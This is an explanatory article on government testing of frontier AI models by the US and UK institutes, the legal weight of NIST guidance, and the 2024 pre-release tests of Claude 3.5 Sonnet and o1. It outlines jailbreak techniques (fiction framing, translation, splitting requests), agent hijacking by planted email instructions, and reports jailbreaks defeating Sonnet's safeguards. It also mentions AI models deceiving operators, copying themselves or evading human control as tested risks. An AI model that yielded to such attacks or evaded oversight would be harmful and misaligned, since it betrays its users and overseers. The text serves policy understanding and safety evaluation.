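# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models and the Effect of US Federal Standards on Industry

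## What frontier model testing and federal standards are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available, so models that qualified in 2023 no longer do. Current examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical teams to test such models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The US team is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

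NIST also publishes guidance on testing and securing AI systems, but federal law does not by itself require private developers to follow it. Whether the guidance has any practical effect depends on contracts, other laws, the companies' own interests, and some legal distinctions that the word "standard" often obscures.

### Why a government runs its own tests

Developers test their own models before release and know them better than any outsider does. One reason for government to test them too is that officials with security clearances sometimes know things that companies don't. A company's chemists can check whether a model's answer is correct, but companies usually cannot know which step has held up real weapons programmes, or which software flaws a foreign intelligence service is currently using. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, according to its official page, NIST's *Center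 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But its staff develop methods with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and classified knowledge can shape an unclassified test without appearing in it.

A public tester also has no product to sell, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model faces a delay that costs money. The usual comparison is with cars. US government researchers run cars with crash test dummies into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards, while AI companies have largely policed themselves, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Government testing can still be subject to political pressure, and critics in the same report feared that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. The centre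 has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which is enough to check some of the developers' work but hardly enough to replace it.

Governments also have reason to test AI models because they buy them and are targets of cyberattacks. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security, Executive Order 14409, told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems, military networks and civilian federal networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). People who defend those networks need to know what an attacker could do with the newest model. A department that wants an AI assistant to read its email needs to know, ideally before signing a contract, whether a hostile email could take control of the assistant.

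### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. In October 2026, Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A high score on this kind of test shows that the model contains dangerous knowledge, but not that an ordinary user could extract or use it.

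A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's refusals and filters withstand misuse. If a model refuses to plan an attack on a water plant's controls, the tester might rewrite the request as a scene in a novel, translate it into a less common language, or split it into a dozen harmless-looking questions. These tricks are called jailbreaks. The useful results are how often jailbreaks succeed, how many hours a skilled person needs to find one, and whether the same one works on many different requests, since a jailbreak that works on any request can spread to people with no skill.

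A hijacking test checks whether an attacker can turn an AI agent against its user. Agents are models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them contains an instruction for the agent to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent receives both the user's instructions and the messages as text, so it can mistake one for the other. The tester plants many such messages and counts how often the agent obeys them.

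An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than with the other tools they have. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and set both the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. In a hypothetical study where 30 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 out of 100 without it, the measured uplift is ten percentage points. This method comes closest to answering the question a government has, but it is slow, and chance is a serious problem at affordable sample sizes. In this example, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 2 points to plus 22, so officials could read the result as alarming or negligible.

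In July 2026 NIST announced a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). It is easy to confuse with CAISSI's evaluations, which concern risks to national security.

### What a tester has access to

What a test can find depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. The most limited access is through the public service, where testers get the same terms as any customer, all the filters are on, and the company may well suspend an account that asks many questions about nerve agents. A developer may instead give a government access before release, which makes a pre-deployment evaluation possible. It may also supply a version with reduced safeguards, which has its filters switched off or was never trained to refuse requests. It can also share the model's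 written reasoning, or explain how its defences work so that testers know where to look for weaknesses. The fullest access is to the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government can test one without asking the developer.

Testers measuring a model's abilities need a version with reduced safeguards, because refusals hide what the model can do. A model that could solve 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test but declines half of them, spread evenly over easy and hard, scores 30 per cent. A tester who saw only the public version would report a model half as capable as the one an attacker would have after a successful jailbreak. To evaluate the safeguards themselves, the tester needs the defences exactly as customers will meet them. A thorough examination of a closed model therefore requires both versions, and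 in the United States the developer decides whether to hand over either, because CAISI works through voluntary agreements.

### Why NIST cannot regulate

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes it as "a nonregulatory Federal agency" whose mission is to promote measurement science, standards and technology. Its staff do research, keep reference materials and take part in technology development. IEEE's *NIST* adds that the agency does not enforce standards as mandatory requirements.

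A US agency can bind private companies only where Congress has given it the power, and Congress has not given NIST the power to license AI models, inspect their developers or fine anyone for ignoring its advice. A president generally cannot supply that power by executive order, and Trump has not tried. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June 2026 order, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The order does not let the government require a licence, permit or advance clearance before a developer builds or releases a model, as Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* reported.

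### Guidelines, standards, procurement rules and regulations

A guideline is advice that an agency publishes under its own name. One example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and handling the risks of an AI system. NIST may consult hundreds of organisations while writing a guideline, but it decides what goes in, and companies are not legally required to follow the guideline.

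Companies, officials and other experts negotiate a voluntary consensus standard through a standards body, usually a private one such as the International Organization for Standardization. Circular A-119 sets federal policy on these standards, and the White House's budget office last revised it in January 2016 (OMB, 2016). According to ASTM, itself a standards body, the circular tells agencies to consider whether the process that produced a standard was open, balanced, driven by consensus and fair to those who objected. A NIST guideline is therefore not a consensus standard, however widely people use it, though a standards body may later turn it into one.

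A procurement rule is a condition that the government sets as a buyer. It binds, by contract, only vendors who want the sale. One of three AI orders that Trump signed in July 2025 set principles against bias in the language models that agencies buy, and federal contracts for such models must now include clauses that can make vendors pay for violations, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. A regulation carries penalties and applies to everyone in its scope, whether or not they sell to the government. Federal safety standards for cars are regulations despite their name, which is one reason people hear "federal AI standards" and imagine something much stronger than what NIST produces. A guideline can also become binding without any action by NIST, if a contract or state law that refers to it covers the company in question.

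American law favors standards from private bodies. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and to take part in those bodies' work when that serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. An agency can use something else if the consensus standard conflicts with the law or is impractical, but its head must explain the choice to OMB, which reports the explanations to Congress every year. President Clinton signed the act in March 1996. According to the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, it continued a policy under which the government was turning "from a developer of internal standards to a customer of external standards". NIST coordinates the effort across government, and its *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* describes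 this role as fostering greater reliance on consensus standards. The act imposes no duty on companies. For AI, it gives NIST a legal reason, besides its lack of power, to help industry write a standard instead of issuing a federal one.

The benefits of such standards are hard to establish. In *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a paper written for a NIST research project, Lane (2024) listed their purposes as providing shared terms, norms of accountability, and comparable ways to measure different systems. Many AI standards did not yet exist, and Lane counted testing methods among the urgent gaps. Most standards bodies do not track what happens after they publish a standard. Comparing companies that adopt a voluntary standard with those that do not would be misleading, because the two groups differ from the start. This problem is acute for safety testing. A developer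 that already tests its models carefully has the least to lose by adopting a testing standard, so its good record afterwards is weak evidence that the standard helped. AI standards tend to arrive after the technology is on the market, which Lane saw as an advantage because researchers can compare the same companies before and after a standard is introduced.

### What a request for information is

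A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which an agency asks for evidence and opinions before it drafts guidance or rules. Anyone may respond, and the agency does not have to use the responses. NIST issued an RFI on the security of AI agents in January 2026.

Companies and citizens submit documents by a deadline for both RFIs and binding rules, but an agency making a binding rule has normally already published its proposal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the final rule if it fails to. An RFI gives respondents a chance to influence the text before it is written, but if their replies go unanswered, there is no rule for a court to strike down. NIST often invites comments again on a finished draft of its guidance, as it planned to do with Lane's paper, and those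 comments do not create the legal duties of a rulemaking either.

### CAISSI's mission and its three names

The centre started as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name by 12 October. Documents from before the 2026 change use the name CAISI.

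On its own page the centre is industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems, and NIST lists six tasks for it there:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
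- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, meaning hidden ways to make a system misbehave;
- coordinate methods and evaluations with other federal agencies;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology, and work for American dominance of international standards.

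For the second task, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The wording neither mentions nor excludes the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The list also gives one small office two jobs that can conflict. It is supposed to examine American models for danger, but also to help the companies that make them and defend those companies against foreign regulators. The list does not give the centre power to delay a model's release.

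"Super intelligence" in the new name is the federal government's new term for AI and doesn't imply any threshold of capability. Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, and that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans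 set. It is broad enough to include a program that scores loan applications. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term to put before Congress.

Agencies have applied the order unevenly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page edited the day after the signing, has the new title but still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Giella found the State Department and the Department of Energy using both terms on the same page. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that answers to both governments may find the same system called by two names.

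## 2023 to 2024: the first institutes and the first tests before release

### Bletchley Park and the British institute

Britain founded the first government institute for testing frontier models in November 2023, during a summit on AI safety that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. Sunak had announced it on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November as a permanent home for the Frontier AI Taskforce, until then a temporary team, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The taskforce had also looked for uses of AI in public services, but that work stayed in the ministry, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023).

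At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, a group of 11 countries also agreed with the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. No British law made this agreement binding.

The science ministry, DSIT, set out the institute's purpose in a paper for Parliament, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Staff would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The planned tests covered four areas:

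- abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as hacking and biology;
- harm to society, including manipulation and bias;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself.

DSIT also said the institute would not regulate, declare any system "safe", or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. DSIT's reasons were both political and technical. The technical reason was that evaluations might never find the full extent of a model's abilities, so a good result could not certify that the model was safe.

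Testing began within months. In early 2024, UK AISI tested one frontier model before release, and in April it tested several models that were already public. Even basic jailbreaks got past the public models' safeguards. By its first anniversary, the institute had tested 16 models, though it still had no statutory power to demand access (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials credited the institute's expertise for the companies' cooperation, but they also wanted to work with more companies and expected the government's promised legislation to make this easier.

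### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was set up within NIST in November to develop tests and guidelines. American companies, like British ones, could refuse to give their national institute access to their models. But the order required some of them to tell the government what they were building and what their own tests had found, a requirement Britain had not imposed.

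Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the act within 90 days to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it does. Examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer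 adds safeguards.

It is hard to know whether a model is dangerous in this sense before testing it, so the order also set a provisional threshold that companies could calculate in advance. The threshold covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that minimum size running at full capacity would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days, but real training runs fall well short of full capacity and would take longer.

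A computing threshold is easy to check but is only a rough proxy for danger. A developer with better data or methods can get the same abilities from less computing. The order set a separate figure for biology because a small specialised model might pose a greater risk than a large general one. It therefore also let the Secretary of Commerce revise the numbers.

Companies above the threshold had to report three kinds of information:

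- their training activities, and how they protected these from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. The word "any" left a gap, because a company that had skipped a test had no result to report. The government also received only the company's account of its own tests, rather than access to the model.

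President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the reporting duty lasted about a year at most.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

US AISI got access to the models themselves through a separate, voluntary route. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, US AISI would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, research with each company how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British partner. The US and British institutes had signed their own partnership in April, MeriTalk reported.

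The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's announcement mentioned no minimum period of access, no required tests, and no consequence for a company that released a model against the testers' advice. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include all the frontier companies. Google and Meta, for example, had promised at Bletchley to collaborate on evaluations but were not part of the August deals.

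The companies had their own reasons to sign. A federal agreement that a company can leave is easier for it to accept than a binding state law, and California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", as quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill a month later.

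### How the institutes tested Sonnet and o1

The agreements soon led to joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and then of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI tested each model separately and compared their findings. Both exercises covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards.

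In most of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of all the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the output in the next message. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

For hacking, both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges, a security competition format in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. UK AISI used 15 public challenges and 32 private ones, which a model was less likely to have seen in its training data. British experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. The "technical non-expert" level suits someone such as a software engineer who is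 new to security, and the "apprentice" level suits someone with one to three years of professional experience. Each model got ten attempts at a challenge, and one success was enough to count it as solved. This scoring is reasonable for hacking because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

In biology, US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research that has scores from experts with PhD-level training. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. For AI development, US AISI gave the models nine challenges in improving the quality or speed of another machine-learning model, scored so that zero meant no improvement and 100 per cent matched the best human result. UK AISI used its own tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning.

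The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June 2024 version, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, with o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of these models. The table shows the main scores next to the best result from any comparison model.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
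| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences amount to very few tasks. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges and the best older model solved 14. At the apprentice level, Sonnet solved five challenges and its predecessor solved four. The best comparison model for o1 at that level was the upgraded Sonnet, which scored 46 per cent in December after scoring 36 per cent in the first test. UK AISI counted 14 apprentice challenges in the first test and 13 in the second, so solving five and then six would produce those scores. A ten-point gap between two models on this test is therefore weak evidence of which is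 the better hacker.

### What the Sonnet test found

The results are more useful as a rough indication of Sonnet's skill level. Neither Sonnet nor any comparison model solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. UK AISI's staff also worked through three difficult challenges with Sonnet, giving it hints or correcting its steps, to see how much a human would have to contribute. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that Sonnet sometimes found the right weakness or made a correct plan but did not complete any of the three, even with help.

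In biology, Sonnet did worse than the human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when US AISI gave it a programming environment with standard biology software, and clearly worse without it.

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reported "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results. This seems too strong for biology, because US AISI tested ordinary research skills rather than knowledge of weapons, and a multiple-choice format lets a model eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. US AISI and UK AISI themselves suggested uplift studies in a real laboratory as a better guide to a model's practical effect.

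The advocacy group's claims about safeguards were better supported. US AISI got Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests by using variants of publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI found that an attack designed for the older Sonnet still worked unchanged on the new one, and concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes said earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. They had tested only the defences built into the model, and a developer can also monitor accounts and ban users. Weak safeguards also matter less when the model can't do much harm, and the hacking scores were still modest.

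### What the o1 test found

The clearest advance in the second exercise was in cryptography. OpenAI's model solved every Cybench challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* otherwise rated the model's performance as largely on a par with that of the older models. Specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, helped with the hacking evaluation and read transcripts of the model's attempts. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology evaluation.

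On biology, o1 scored below the human experts in every category except tables, where it was about equal. It also reached the expert level on cloning questions when US AISI took the most common of 20 answers to each one. The testers rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, although many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379.

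The institutes received an early version of o1 that had faults in how it called tools and formatted its output. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, but this probably didn't remove the problem. On one set of tasks that required the model to use unreliable tools, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) recorded a success rate of 24 per cent for o1 and 73 per cent for its predecessor, o1-preview. Such a large drop from the older model suggests that the test measured the faults as much as o1's ability. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, and the institutes published no evaluation of o1's safeguards.

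### The limits of both tests

The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to take them as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. The testers had limited time with each model before release, while customers would have months to find better ways of using it or getting around its defences. The testers also tried only simple agent designs and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

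Both companies received the findings before they released their models. The public saw them four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's safety report on o1, its system card, mentioned the government tests but said they were "not included in this report". Outsiders could not tell from either institute's publication whether the findings had led to any change in a model.

These scores soon became outdated. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later reported that models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent by the report's publication. Those averages are not directly comparable with the best-of-ten scores above, but the trend shows why evaluating one model could not establish much about the next.

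### TRAINS and the international network

Other agencies had helped US AISI test o1, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department made that help a standing arrangement. It announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), chaired by US AISI. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA and ten national laboratories. NIST had few specialists of its own in nuclear weapons or military hacking, and TRAINS gave it regular access to those at other agencies.

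In the same week, the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not a member. The network aimed to make tests comparable across countries, so that a developer would not face ten different tests of the same model. It had no authority over companies or its own members.

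Its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, was deliberately easy. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. Their experts met weekly to coordinate. The participants knew that models had probably outgrown the first two benchmarks, but NIST explained that the aim was to learn how to run a test together, not to find out anything new about the model.

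### The first guidance on misuse risk

Biden's order had also given NIST 270 days to write guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. US AISI published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. Like NIST's other guidelines, it was voluntary.

The draft asked developers to work out, before training, who might misuse the planned model and how, estimate its likely abilities from earlier models, and decide how much risk to accept. They should protect the weights from theft in proportion to the risk. Once the model existed, they should measure its dangerous abilities, have red teams attack its safeguards, and release it only if the remaining risk was within the limit they had set. After release, they should watch for and respond to misuse, and publish information about their methods and findings.

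Advocates of open models objected that this advice assumed a company keeps control of its model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor users, ban an account or withdraw the model later, so it could not follow much of the advice on what to do after release. They also argued that testers should measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Without that comparison, a tester could count freely available knowledge against an open model. But this argument can justify a series of releases that each add little risk beyond the one before, while the total risk grows.

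Critics who found the guidance too weak objected that each company chose its own limit for acceptable risk and judged for itself whether it had stayed within it. The guidance covered only deliberate misuse, not harm that a model might cause without a malicious user. Some of these critics were harsher about two companion documents that NIST wrote under the same order. They complained that the guidance on secure software development left out the possibility that releasing a model could itself be dangerous. They also thought that the profile of generative AI risks relied too heavily on a study that had found little biological uplift over a web search. The study had tested models behind a company's interface, and its result might not hold for a model that anyone could download and modify.

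US AISI released a second draft in January 2025. It moved closer to the position of open-model advocates by giving marginal risk a larger role and adding advice for open models. It also extended responsibility beyond the original developer to companies that host models or build products on them. New appendices on evaluation methods and on the risks of hacking and of chemical and biological misuse met some of the demands for more substance. But the guidance remained voluntary, and developers still set their own limits. The comment period ran until March, but by then Trump had rescinded the order that called for the document.

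## 2025: a change of aims, and tests of how easily AI agents are hijacked

### After Executive Order 14110

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had given the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) much of its work. The order was one of 78 earlier actions revoked through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The institute continued to operate, and its voluntary agreements with companies remained in place.

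Three days later, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

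Staff cuts looked like the more immediate danger. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. Two weeks later, news reports suggested that the administration would dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those on probation. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation.

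NIST dismissed 73 people in early March, none of them technical staff. Axios (2025) attributed the institute's survival to pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise. It also reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an unannounced testing agreement with the institute under Biden. Musk was by then leading the cost-cutting drive that threatened the institute.

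### From US AISI to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted "light-touch" AI standards like those in cybersecurity. On 3 June he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

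Lutnick did not name any of these standards, and it is hard to see which he meant. US AISI had published voluntary draft guidance and a few test results, and no company had needed its permission to release a model. The binding duty to report had come from Biden's order and had already ended. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School found the language "somewhat contradictory", because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators (Carvao (2025)).

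The institute's stated purpose had changed. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce had based the institute's strategy on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. In his statement, Lutnick instead presented testing as a service to American industry and national security. The table compares the two missions, with the first drawn from Biden's order and the institute's early work.

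| Subject | US AISI, 2023 to January 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Make AI safe so that people can benefit from it | Help industry test and secure commercial AI, and promote US innovation |
| Access to American models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Covered | Covered, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered in Biden's order | Not mentioned |
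| Models that evade human control | Covered in Biden's order | Not mentioned |
| Adversaries' models | No separate task | Assess their abilities, adoption, security flaws and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Develop comparable tests with other institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards |

The testing of American models changed least. CAISI still chaired TRAINS, the taskforce of security and science agencies, and continued to work with its British counterpart. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, although the parties renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the new action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said such agreements give CAISI privileged access before and after release, confidential sharing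 of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak its models.

Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under the new name. A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The group's view better fits the centre's testing of American models, while Carvao's better fits its new work on foreign models and foreign regulation.

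### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House released its plan on 23 July 2025. It contained more than 90 recommended actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI the following tasks, many of them shared with other agencies:

- test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, and keep the necessary tests up to date;
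- assess adversaries' AI systems, as Lutnick's statement had already directed;
- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate;
- help gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects;
- help American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders;
- help write technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and advise on an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies;
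- publish guidelines for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods;
- help set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats, and help incident response teams prepare for AI failures;
- support military-funded research on how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them resist attacks, and help organise a hackathon in which academics look for flaws in AI systems;
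- recruit leading AI researchers.

The research task partly filled a gap in Lutnick's mission statement, which did not mention control. The plan also restored nuclear and radiological weapons to the list of risks and gave a reason for testing American models that does not depend on distrust of American companies. It argued that, because the United States leads in AI, the dangerous capabilities found in its models show what adversaries will soon have.

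All of this was advice to agencies and gave CAISI no authority over developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the section on national security evaluations but wrote that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out (Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). By March 2026 CAISI had published assessments of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, but NIST was still planning a workshop for the data centre standard.

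Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. A commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, likened this to the top-down censorship the administration said it was fighting. NIST still listed the revised framework as future work eight months later.

### Britain moves from "safety" to "security"

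Britain had renamed its institute four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. It would work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and producing child sexual abuse images. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

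Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That was not quite right, because the government's 2023 plan for the institute had included tests for manipulation and bias. Kyle said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, was not convinced and warned that a range of harms might now go unaddressed (Meyer, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, 2025).

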